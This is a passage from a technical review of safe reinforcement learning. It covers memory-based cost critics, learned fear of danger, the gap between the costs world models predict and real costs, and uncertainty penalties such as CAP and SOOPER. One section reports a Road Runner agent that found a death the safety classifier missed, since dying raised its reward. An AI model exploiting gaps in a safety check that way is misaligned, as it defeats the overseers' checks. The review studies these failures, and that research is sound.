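The factor β controls how much the memory counts. If it stayed high, the critic would end up overestimating, and the agent would avoid places that are safe. MICE therefore compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost in episodes that the current policy has run, and updates β:

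new β = max(0, γⁿ × (β − α × bias / extra cost)),

where the bias is the estimate minus the true value, α is the step size and n is the number of updates so far. Suppose β is 1, α is 0.1 and the extra cost is 0.5. An estimate that is 2 too low raises β to 1.4, and one that is 2 too high lowers it to 0.6, in both cases before multiplication by γⁿ. That last factor makes the extra cost fade over time. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500.

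The policy update can follow either CPO or PID Lagrangian. Both versions keep each new policy close to the previous one, so that the stored states remain relevant to the states the agent visits next.

### Results and guarantees for MICE

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight main tasks, each for ten million steps with six random seeds. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot or a car had to reach goals without entering hazards, or circle an area without crossing its boundaries. In the other four, simulated robots had to run in a straight line without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit was 25. They compared MICE with PID Lagrangian, a projection method called CUP, and Saute and Simmer, which both add the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes.

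In the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. It was about as safe there as Saute and Simmer, which aim for no violations, and earned more reward than they did. PID Lagrangian earned more than MICE in one running task, but only while exceeding the limit. These results, too, appear only as curves. Agents that stayed within the limit could still incur some cost.

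The critics' estimates came close to the true costs as training went on. To check whether MICE worked only by making the agent more cautious, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost from memory with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. It therefore matters where the extra cost applies. Comparing each state with more neighbours made the policy safer but slowed training.

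These experiments support the claim that raising the estimates around recent violations reduces new ones, but they don't establish that MICE works by preventing forgetting. Gao and colleagues argue that it does, but they describe the memory as holding unsafe states from the previous round of training. It would therefore hold little when an agent has been safe for a while, which is when forgetting sets in. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer is better suited to that situation.

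The formal guarantees are also limited. One theorem gives an upper bound on the expected cost of the next policy, which is lower than CPO's bound by the total extra cost. With the paper's settings, however, the remaining term in the bound is 1,400 times the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy causes in any state. If that change is only 0.1, the term is 140, far above the cost limit of 25.

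Another theorem states that the critic converges to the correct values. It assumes a table with one entry per state and action, so nothing is forgotten. It also assumes that the agent tries every action, including the harmful ones, infinitely often in every state.

### Filling the memory without causing harm

With both methods, the agent learns about a danger by running into it. This does not matter in a game, but a car should not have to hit pedestrians to build a useful memory. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest filling the memory from existing driving recordings. The recorded drivers may behave differently from the agent, so the examples would need reweighting.

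Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame for about four hours and block disastrous actions just before they happened. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no disasters and still played well.

The human labour grows as the agent becomes safer. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted disaster in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples of attempted disasters took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid disasters, it attempted one in about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

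Another approach is to show the agent examples of danger. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, took this idea from young animals that learn fear from their parents. They trained a memory network on a small set of image sequences leading to danger, then gave the agent a penalty whenever its recent experience resembled them. They tested it in a simulated walk along a pavement, where leaving the pavement ended the episode but brought no penalty from the environment. The agent learned to avoid the danger without first having to experience it. Someone has to know the danger and supply the examples, so the method doesn't help with harms nobody has foreseen.

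### When resemblance misleads

A memory of danger is useful only if similar states are about equally dangerous. Sanchez and colleagues criticise memories built on single states for this reason. A car that has stored a collision may learn to avoid all other vehicles instead of learning to drive among them. The researchers instead store short sequences, so that the network can distinguish a vehicle that is only nearby from one on a collision course. Their results still depended on a threshold for the fear response, and some settings produced behaviour that they compare to an anxiety disorder.

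The opposite mistake, missing a harmful move, is more dangerous. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues' classifier was meant to detect moves that would let a coyote catch the player. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die that the classifier missed. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. This position looked unlike the classifier's training examples.

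The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision. A learned memory of danger is therefore also an estimate that can be wrong, and an agent will tend to find its errors if a disaster increases the agent's reward.

The fear model also systematically overstates the probability of disaster, because half of its training examples are dangerous. If only 1 in 100 recorded states is in the danger zone, a state with an average 1% chance of leading to disaster would receive a score of 0.5. The scores can still rank states correctly, but the fear factor has to be lowered to compensate. If it is too high, the agent avoids states it would need to visit to learn that they are safe.

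### Errors that a memory cannot correct

MICE stores a state in its memory if the agent incurred a positive cost there. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the environment supplied costs without noise. If the costs came from a learned model that predicts 0 for a harmful shortcut, MICE would never store that shortcut.

The correction of β would fail in the same way, because it needs the true cost, which MICE estimates by adding up the costs in recent episodes. If those costs come from the faulty model, the sum is also too low, and a critic that matches it appears unbiased. For noisy costs, Gao and colleagues suggest storing a state when its expected total cost is above a threshold. This smooths out random errors, but it does not help when the model consistently leaves out a harm. MICE can therefore correct errors in how the critic totals the model's costs, but it cannot add costs that the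 model omits.

Intrinsic fear is less exposed to this problem because its labels come from disasters that have happened, but someone or something still has to recognise those disasters.

### A safer agent has less to learn from

Even a perfect record of past violations may not be enough, because it covers only earlier policies' failures. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy makes its own risk harder to estimate. They consider states from which the policy will eventually break a rule. A few episodes are enough to measure the risk if the policy always does so after about 10 steps, but they give a much less reliable estimate if it can take anywhere from 100 to 10,000 steps. Under their assumptions, a safer policy makes the number of steps before a violation more variable, and the upper bound on the estimation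 error grows. They also measured the error itself, because a growing bound does not prove that the error grows.

In nearly all of 14 simulated tasks, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer towards the end of training. The buffer had room for all two million steps, so no violations were discarded, but their share shrank as other steps were added. Yang and colleagues trained on batches of 256 steps. If violations make up 1% of the buffer, about 8% of such batches contain none. If they make up 0.1%, about 77% contain none. Their agents' costs still jumped from time to time, even in the final stages of training.

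To address this, Yang and colleagues add a second policy that deliberately seeks violations while staying close to the main policy. It collects half the data whenever the agent estimates that its states are, on average, more than 95% safe. Training reweights these data so that they do not distort the estimates for the main policy. The share of violations rose about tenfold in most tasks, and the estimates became more accurate in the four tasks where Yang and colleagues examined the errors.

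The average number of violating steps per episode also fell, from 2.23 to 0.33 in a task with a hopping robot and from 0.61 to 0.09 in a navigation task, with little change in reward. In an object-pushing task, it fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but a simpler method with a fixed penalty reached 0.38.

Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where the extra violations harm nobody. A robot that learns among people could not use it safely, and a learned simulator would help only if it predicted the harm correctly.

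## How far can real costs exceed the costs a model predicts?

An agent that trains inside a world model updates its policy using only predicted costs, so a policy can look safe in the model's predictions but exceed the cost limit in the real environment. In the two main settings that Shmueli and Shperberg measured, predicted cost was about a third below real cost. In theory the gap can be much larger, even if the world model is almost right at every step.

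### Two sources of error

Shmueli and Shperberg prove an exact formula for the gap. Suppose the same policy runs twice from the same starting states, once in the real environment and once in the world model, for the 14 steps that their agents imagine. Then

real cost − predicted cost = sum over t of γ^t × (B_c(t) + γ × B_V(t)),

where t runs from 0 to 13 and γ is the discount factor. The two terms are:

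- B_c(t), the error in the cost of the current step. This is the real cost of step t minus the cost model's prediction for it.
- B_V(t), the error in where the step leads. This is the cost the models predict from the real next state onwards, minus the cost they predict from the next state that the world model expects.

Both are averages over the states and actions the policy actually reaches at step t. A positive value means the models underestimate the cost.

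The formula is exact because the predicted cost can be turned into the real cost one step at a time, by following the real environment for more and more steps and letting the models predict the cost of the rest. The total is the predicted cost with no real steps and the real cost with 14. Each extra real step changes the total by exactly that step's two errors, after discounting, so the changes add up to the whole gap.

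For example, a car approaches a bend. The first step costs nothing. On the second step the car may leave the road, which costs 1. This happens 30% of the time, but the world model predicts 10%, and the cost model predicts a cost of 0.8 for leaving the road. Without discounting, the real cost is 0.3 on average and the predicted cost is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the gap is 0.22. The cost model's error accounts for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of it. The world model's error accounts for the other 0.16, because the predicted cost averages 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 over the real next states but only 0.08 over those the world model predicts.

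If the cost model scored leaving the road at 0, the formula would assign the whole gap of 0.3 to the cost model, even though the world model would still be wrong about the bend. So when the cost model misses a harm, the formula doesn't count the world model's mistakes about that harm. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a small gap does not prove that the models are accurate.

Both terms are averages over the states the policy actually reaches, so model errors in other states do not affect them. The formula is therefore less demanding than one that requires accurate predictions everywhere. But training keeps changing the policy, and the next policy may reach states where the models are less accurate.

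The agent relies on its cost critic to estimate costs after the imagined steps, which adds a third error. If the agent imagines all 14 steps, the extra gap is 0.99^14, or about 0.87, times the amount by which the critic underestimates cost at the last imagined state. Predicted cost can therefore be far too low even if the other two models are perfect for all 14 steps.

### A safety margin from model error

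If engineers knew how large the errors were, they could require predicted cost to stay below the limit by a safe margin. Shmueli and Shperberg derive such a margin from their formula. For 14 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, it is

13.1 × cost-model error + 83.2 × maximum cost × transition error.

The cost-model error is an upper limit on the size of B_c at any step. The transition error measures how far the world model's probabilities for the next state are from the real ones. It is the largest difference in the probability of any one event, averaged over the states the policy reaches, and is 0.2 in the car example. The maximum cost is the width of the range that contains the real and predicted step costs.

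Discounting reduces the count of 14 steps to 13.1. Transition errors weigh more because they can affect every later step. A mistake at the first step can change 13 later costs, one at the second can change 12, and so on. These counts add up to 91, or 83.2 after discounting.

Shmueli and Shperberg tried to work out the margin for a simulated two-legged robot that incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The cost model's average error was about 0.004, which adds only 0.05 to the margin. The cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps comes to 0.33 per 14-step window, and 0.05 is about a sixth of that. The whole margin would fit within the limit only if the transition error were below about 0.003.

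When the transition error is above 0.16, the margin is useless because it exceeds the largest gap any model could produce, which is 13.1 times the maximum cost. Shmueli and Shperberg could not show that their error was below 0.16. They compared the world model's prediction of each next state with its revised estimate after the real observation arrived. By the same measure of distance, the two differed by 0.73 per agent for the robot and 0.66 in StarCraft. Even a perfect model would revise its estimate after an observation, so these figures probably overstate the error, and the true error could be small.

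Teams add another source of error because the world model predicts each agent's next state independently, given the present situation. Suppose two cars always do the same thing, stopping half the time and going half the time. A model that predicts each car perfectly but independently gives a 50% chance that one stops and the other goes. This never happens, so the model's transition error is 0.5.

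### How large the gap can be in the worst case

Margins like this one come from the simulation lemma, a result about how one-step errors build up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it gives such large margins. The standard proof adds the same share of misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

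Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the real and predicted distributions still overlaps. If the transition error is at most δ in every state, at least a share (1 − δ)^t of the probability still overlaps after t steps. With a perfect cost model and step costs between 0 and 1, the gap over an unlimited number of steps is then at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

At γ = 0.99, the total cost can be at most 100. For a transition error of 0.01, the old bound on the gap is 99 and the new one is about 50. For an error of 0.1, the old bound is 990 and the new one is 91.

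This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose an agent cannot leave a hazard that costs 1 per step, but the world model predicts a 1% chance at each step of escaping for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real discounted cost is 100, but the one-percentage-point error lowers the predicted cost to about 50.

Even with the better bound, the safety margin is too large. Over 14 steps, the bound reduces the transition part of the margin from 13.3 to about 7.6 when the transition error is 0.16, but only from 0.83 to 0.80 when the error is 0.01, which is still more than twice the robot's limit of 0.33 per window. The bound also requires the error to be small in every state, while Shmueli and Shperberg need only a small average error over the states the policy visits. Ma and colleagues use a related bound in CAP, which adds a penalty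 where the model is unsure.

### The gap in practice

Shmueli and Shperberg then measured the gap between real and predicted costs in 18 runs, three in each of six settings. One setting was the StarCraft battle with eight soldiers on each side and a cost limit of 0. The other five used the two-legged robot, with different cost limits and rules for how heavily to penalize cost. They averaged the results over the last tenth of each run.

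| Task and cost limit | Price of cost | Predicted cost per window | Real cost per window | Share of real cost missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 0 | learned, starting near 0 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 33% |
| Robot, 25 | learned, starting near 0 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 35% |
| Robot, 25 | learned, starting at 1 | 0.092 | 0.281 | 67% |
| Robot, 25 | fixed at 1 | 0.006 | 0.035 | about 80% |
| Robot, 5 | learned, starting at 1 | 0.014 | 0.068 | about 80% |
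| Robot, 5 | fixed at 1 | −0.011 | 0.009 | over 100% |

Predicted cost was too low in 17 of the 18 runs. In the exception, the real cost was only 0.004 per window. The last row passes 100% because the cost model can predict slightly negative costs. Most of the high percentages come from policies that caused very little cost, so those underestimates were small in absolute terms.

The third row is more worrying, because the real cost was about 21 and the predicted cost about 7 when scaled up to an episode of 1,000 steps. Both are below the limit of 25, but if the limit had been 15, the policy would have broken it while seeming to meet it based on the predicted cost.

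The 35% figure for the robot is uncertain because its three runs gave 68%, 23% and 4%. The StarCraft gap of 0.35 is steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs.

The measure also only approximates the gap in the formula. Shmueli and Shperberg calculated the predicted cost of a window by multiplying the average cost per imagined step by 13.1. For the real cost, they divided each episode's cost by its length and multiplied by the same number. This treats cost as evenly spread over the episode. If a team loses two soldiers in a battle of 28 steps, both in the second half, the method assigns about one loss to each half. The average is correct, but the real cost of the worst window is twice the estimate.

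The starting states also differ, although the formula assumes they are the same. Imagined runs start from stored states, some of which older policies visited, while the real figure averages over whole episodes. The direction of the gap is too consistent to be chance, but a mismatch that affects all the runs could explain part of the gap.

### Which model was wrong?

In StarCraft, the cost model contributed little to the gap between real and predicted costs. On recorded states, its average error was 0.00034 per step, less than 1% of the real cost of 0.083. The world model is the more likely source. Shmueli and Shperberg estimated the world model's error by comparing the cost critic's values for the real next states with those for the predicted ones. The real states had higher values in all three runs, by an average of 0.063 per step.

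This estimate gets the direction of the gap right but overstates its size. Added up over 14 steps, it comes to about 0.8, more than twice the measured gap. One likely reason is that the critic also counts costs after the window ends.

For the robot, neither model explains the gap. In the runs with a limit of 25 and a learned penalty weight that started near 0, the two estimated errors add up to about 0.002 per window, a tenth of the measured gap of 0.020. The estimates may miss errors that matter, or the measured gap may partly reflect the different starting states.

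A low average error also doesn't show that a cost model can identify harmful steps. Suppose one step in a hundred costs 1 and the rest cost nothing. A cost model that predicts 0.01 for every step has an average error of 0, but an agent relying on it has no reason to avoid the harmful step. Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured how often their cost model identifies the steps on which a soldier dies.

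The bias does not seem to depend on the agent looking for low cost estimates. In further StarCraft runs with a cost limit of 4, the estimated world-model error was positive under all six rules for setting the price, including one that fixed the price at 0, so that its policy ignored cost. However, winning a battle and keeping soldiers alive tend to go together, so an agent that pursues only reward may still favour actions whose losses the world model underestimates.

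### Judging states that could never occur

A world model can also predict a state that could never exist, such as a car halfway through a wall. Neither real data nor the rules of the environment determine what such a state should cost. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this problem for rewards in a simple video game called Shooter.

In the game, a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 if the hit is in the middle of a target. The shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. One world model predicted each pixel of the next image from a small patch around that pixel. The patch was too small to show the bullet arriving below the target, so the model produced malformed explosions. A reward function that gives points only for correct explosions gives none for these hits.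 The function is right about every image the game can produce, but the agent plans with the model's malformed images, which never occur in the game.

Talvitie compared this "perfect" reward function with a learned one. To train the learned one, he ran the game and the world model side by side with the same actions, and labelled each imagined image with the reward the game gave at that step. He also tried two ways of training the world model. The standard way uses real images, and the other also teaches the model to recover from its own flawed images.

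With the small patch, planning with the perfect reward function failed under both methods. With the second method and the reward model trained on imagined images, the agent played about as well as one with a perfect world model. When the world model had enough input to predict every pixel, the choice of reward function mattered much less.

Talvitie also proves that the error in the predicted total reward is at most the discounted sum of the average differences between the real reward at each step and the reward assigned to the imagined state at that step. The imagined states can be wrong as long as their rewards are right. The proof assumes an environment without randomness and imagined runs whose actions do not depend on what the agent sees. A trained agent normally reacts to what it sees, so the guarantee does not directly apply to agents like those of Shmueli and Shperberg.

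With costs, the same failure leads to underestimation. A cost model that has learned to recognise real collisions may give a garbled imagined one a cost of 0. In the formula for the gap, this mistake counts towards B_V, because B_c covers only states that the agent really reached. So although the cost model in StarCraft had a low error on real states, it may still predict costs badly in imagined ones, and that error would be included in the estimate for the world model.

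### When the model prefers the more costly policy

Errors in predicted cost are more dangerous when they differ between policies, because they can make a more harmful policy look safer than a less harmful one. If the model underestimated every policy's cost by a third, the safest policy would still have the lowest predicted cost.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model puts at least one pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks every pair correctly or rates them all the same. A model therefore can't fail to tell only some policies apart without also preferring the worse policy in at least one pair. The proof assumes that the agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random, but restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not help. The paper deals with rewards, but its mathematics also covers costs with the signs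 reversed.

The reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and training may never compare the two. The paper therefore also asks when a model can reverse two policies by more than a chosen tolerance, both in its own predictions and in reality. For step rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and a transition error of at most δ in every state, no such reversal is possible if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ.

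The left side is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. With a transition error of 0.01, the agent can safely plan 11 steps ahead, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, it plans 100 steps ahead, and the transition error would have to be about 0.0001 or less for this to be safe.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so a less accurate model may still rank the policies that matter correctly. Shmueli and Shperberg provide some evidence that their model did. In the StarCraft battle with a cost limit of 0, agents that ignored cost lost an average of 5.28 soldiers per battle, while agents that gave predicted cost a fixed weight of 1 lost 1.75. The predictions were useful for choosing actions, even though they were too low in similar runs with a learned weight.

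### Harms that nobody specified

All these gaps concern a cost that someone has defined. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes two failures that can look alike from outside. In the first, the designer has specified a harm, but the models underestimate it. In the second, the harm is missing from the reward, the cost and the constraints, so the agent ignores the harm even if it predicts the physical consequences perfectly.

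Suppose the cost for a delivery robot counts collisions with people but not blocked wheelchair ramps. If the models underestimate collisions, the real cost will be higher than the predicted cost, and comparing the two will reveal the error. But parking on a ramp adds nothing to either cost, so the gap is 0 and the models appear perfectly accurate. A harm that the designer did specify also stays hidden if no sensor or person reports it.

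Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest point at which safety-relevant information went wrong. If a car hits someone because its training data had too few examples of braking on ice, the failure lies in the data, even though the gap also led to a wrong prediction and a bad plan. If the car predicted the collision correctly but its cost function assigned no cost to it, the failure lies in the specification, and a better world model would not have prevented it. To tell these cases apart, investigators need records of what the car observed, what it predicted for each option and what it did.

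## Does it help to add a penalty where the model is unsure?

Predicted costs tend to be too low. One remedy is to add a penalty to each prediction, largest where the model has the least evidence, and require the agent to keep the total within the cost limit. If the penalty is everywhere at least as large as the model's error, any policy that passes this stricter test also meets the limit in the real environment. But a penalty that large can rule out every policy. Researchers therefore use smaller penalties, which don't guarantee safety, or give the agent a safe policy to fall back on.

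### How a penalty limits the real cost

An early method of this kind is CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021. It rests on an upper bound:

real cost per step ≤ average of (c + γ × β × u) over the imagined steps.

Here c is the cost of the step, β is the highest total cost that can follow from any state, and u is an upper limit on the world model's transition error for the step's state and action. At each imagined step, the world model assigns a probability of at most u to the wrong next states. At worst, the predicted future cost from those states is zero, while the states that would really follow lead to a cost of β.

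Suppose γ is 0.99, β is 10 and the transition error is at most 0.002. The penalty is then about 0.02 per step. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.07 per step has a true cost of at most 0.09, so it is safe under a limit of 0.1.

Shmueli and Shperberg's exact formula for the gap averages the errors over states the policy reaches in reality. CAP's bound averages them over imagined states, so the agent can calculate it before running the policy.

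The agent still needs a value for u. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, it can estimate each transition probability from how often each outcome has occurred. Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the following value is large enough for every state and action at once:

u = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the agent has taken this action in this state. To cover all K policies of a training run, the 4 in the logarithm becomes 4K. With probability 1 − δ, every policy that passes the inflated test during training then meets the real limit.

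This guarantee assumes that β and the cost of every step are known, and that the agent has to learn only the transitions. It does not cover the random policy that collects CAP's first data.

### Why the proven penalty can leave no permitted policy

Ma and colleagues tested CAP in a gridworld with 64 squares and four moves. For δ = 5%, the formula gives u = 8.9/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried a given move from a given square. A transition error cannot exceed 1, so u is uninformative until n reaches 80.

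The factor β makes the problem much worse. If a step can cost up to 1 and γ is 0.99, β can be as high as 100, which makes the penalty 882/√n per step. The cost limit in the gridworld was 0.1, apparently as an average per step. The penalty alone stays above this limit until the agent has tried the same move about 78 million times, but a training run had only 15,000 steps. Every policy has to make some move, so every policy fails the test, even a harmless one.

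Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use a simpler penalty in practice:

u = κ/√n.

With κ = 1, the penalty is 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. It still shrinks at the rate the theory suggests, but it may be smaller than the model's error, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The right κ depends on the task and the stage of training. CAP starts at 10 and halves κ until at least one policy passes the test, so the agent begins about as cautious as it can be. After each episode, it updates κ from the measured cost:

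κ = max(0, κ + α × (measured cost − cost limit)),

where α is the step size. This looks like the rule for the price of cost when measured cost drives it, but κ affects some actions far more than others. An increase of 0.15 in κ adds 0.075 to the predicted cost of an action the agent has tried 4 times, but only 0.0015 if it has tried the action 10,000 times. An expensive episode therefore pushes the agent away from unfamiliar actions, whether or not they caused the cost.

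### How well CAP worked

In the gridworld experiment, each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. Ma and colleagues generated 100 gridworlds with random rewards and costs, and trained 30 policies in succession in each. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the limit. A fixed κ of 0.1 reduced this to 0.7, and the tuned κ reduced it to 0. Policies trained with the tuned κ also earned more reward than those trained with any fixed κ above zero, and almost as much as those trained without a penalty.

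The count of zero violations is not a test of the theorem, because these agents used the smaller penalty. The count also seems to exclude the first policy. In the first round, CAP's average reward was higher than that of the best permitted policy, and Ma and colleagues say this is because the first policy may break the limit.

The two larger tasks had too many states to count visits, so CAP measured uncertainty in other ways. In the first task, a simulated two-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. CAP trained an ensemble of five neural networks, each of which predicted the next state and a spread, meaning how far off that prediction might be. The largest of the five spreads served as u. In the second task, a car had to drive round a track without skidding, using only images. Here u was the disagreement among five networks that predicted the next state in compressed form.

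At each step, the agent plans by trying out action sequences in the world model. For the robot, it samples 500 sequences of 30 steps and discards those whose inflated cost exceeds the limit. It keeps the 50 with the highest reward, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats this for five rounds. If fewer than 50 sequences pass, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost, so it can still act even if none pass.

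The table shows the results after 100 episodes with the robot and 200 with the car. Reward and cost are averages over the last ten episodes.

| κ | Robot: reward | Robot: cost (limit 152) | Robot: episodes over limit | Car: reward | Car: cost (limit 0) | Car: episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
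| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| tuned | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

A large enough penalty clearly reduced violations, but a fixed κ of 1 led to fewer violations than the tuned κ in both tasks. Tuning mainly increased reward, because it lowers κ whenever the agent is below the cost limit. The robot ended up using 144 of the 152 units of cost it was allowed. The advantage of tuning is that the designer does not have to guess κ and risk a bad value such as κ = 10, at which the robot never learned to run.

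CAP also needed far less experience than methods without a world model. With the robot, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalizes cost, took a million steps to reach the reward that CAP reached in 100,000. It broke the limit in about 11% of episodes, compared with under 2% for CAP. With the car, FOCOPS, another method without a world model, earned slightly more reward than CAP after a million steps and broke the limit in 58% of episodes. CAP broke it in 47%, so most of its advantage there came from needing fewer episodes.

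### Falling back on a safe policy

A more recent method gives the agent something to do when its doubts are too great. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a prior policy, which is safe but may earn little reward. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their agent, SOOPER, tries out a more ambitious policy, and before each step it adds up three numbers:

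- the cost it has incurred so far in the episode
- the predicted cost of taking the next action and then following the prior policy
- a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way.

If the total is below the cost limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the predicted cost is 8. With a penalty of 4, the total is 22, so the agent takes the action. With a penalty of 8, the total is 26, so the prior policy takes over.

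The ambitious policy trains in the world model. An imagined episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. The ambitious policy therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely earn more by itself. It also receives extra reward for visiting states where the model is unsure, even though uncertainty counts against an action in the safety check. This extra reward encourages the agent to collect data wherever the check allows.

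Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the limit in every episode of training. The theorem requires that:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution
- the environment, reward and cost change smoothly from one state to the next, within known bounds
- the prior policy meets the limit in every environment that fits the initial model, and costs no more from any state than the best permitted policy
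- the model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated, which here means that its margin of error contains the true outcome for every state and action, in every episode.

The theorem's penalty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so the penalty can be as excessive as CAP's. But in SOOPER, an overly large penalty only makes the prior policy take over earlier.

The main proof assumes known costs, but an appendix extends it to learned ones. In this version, the agent adds the cost model's margin of error to the predicted cost. For the guarantee to hold, the true cost must be within this margin of the prediction for every state and action. If a shortcut costs 1 and the model predicts 0, the margin has to be at least 1. If the margin is 0.2, the agent treats the cost as 0.2, and the guarantee does not hold.

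In the experiments, SOOPER learned both reward and cost, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. For five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy with altered physics, such as weaker motors, and then continued training in the original environment. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and earned about as much reward as the best other method that did so, or more. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward without breaking the limit.

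Members of the same group later argued that such penalties are often too cautious. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw several world models that fit the data and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in each. Under a limit of 25, a policy fails if four models predict a cost of about 20 and a fifth predicts 27.

This guarantees safety only if at least one of the models is close to the truth. Suppose a randomly drawn model has a 1% chance of being close enough for one state variable, such as speed. About 300 models then give a 95% chance that at least one is close. With two variables, the chance per model falls to 0.01%, and the agent needs about 30,000 models for the same 95% chance. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. They also point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without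 some prior knowledge of the environment.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All these methods depend on the model being more uncertain where it is more wrong. Tuning κ can correct uncertainty estimates that are too small by the same factor everywhere, but it cannot correct estimates that are low where the error is high.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found a clear case of the first fault in a published world model for a four-legged robot. The model uses the disagreement among five predictors as a penalty. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 is a perfect match. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated model.

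One reason is that all five predictors continue from their shared average prediction at each step, so their disagreement does not grow as the error does. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own prediction, the share rose to 33%. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each number of steps restored the share to 68%, but large errors, which a safety guarantee depends on, were still more common than the model implied. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on safety remains unmeasured.

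Researchers disagree about whether the ranking can be trusted more generally. *UNIQ* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and concludes that only the scale needs adjusting. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) supports this only near the training data. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random. An agent that searches for better policies is likely to try actions that its data barely cover.

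Long imagined runs can also hide errors. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the type of world model that CAP uses for images. They started imagined runs from unfamiliar states and compared them with simulator runs of the same actions. Over 50 steps, the imagined states drifted towards familiar ones, so disagreement fell while the real error grew. The model also predicted too much reward. Disagreement was still informative about single steps, and CAP is probably less exposed to this drift because it plans only 12 steps ahead with images.

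CAP's measure for the running robot has a different weakness. It uses the spread that each network predicts, which can reflect randomness in the environment as well as a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) argues that a measure of what the model does not know has to separate the two. Otherwise, a familiar but bumpy road can receive a larger penalty than an unfamiliar road for which the networks predict too little spread.

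### Harms that are missing from the data

The most serious objection is that a model can be confidently wrong about a harm that is absent from its training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this can happen no matter how much data the model has. In the proof's example, a hidden coin decides the outcome in one region, but all the training data come from a second region, where outcomes do not depend on the coin. A single observation from the first region would reveal how the coin landed, but no amount of data from the second would.

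Young also proves that in such a case, training can lead every network in an ensemble to the same prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero although the real uncertainty has not changed. In another kind of training, closer to that of ordinary ensembles, disagreement depends on the networks' random starting values. Low disagreement is therefore not proof of safety, though neither result means that disagreement is always useless.

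Hidden objects pose a similar problem. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) notes that an ensemble that predicts what a car will observe may show no disagreement about vehicles that are out of sight.

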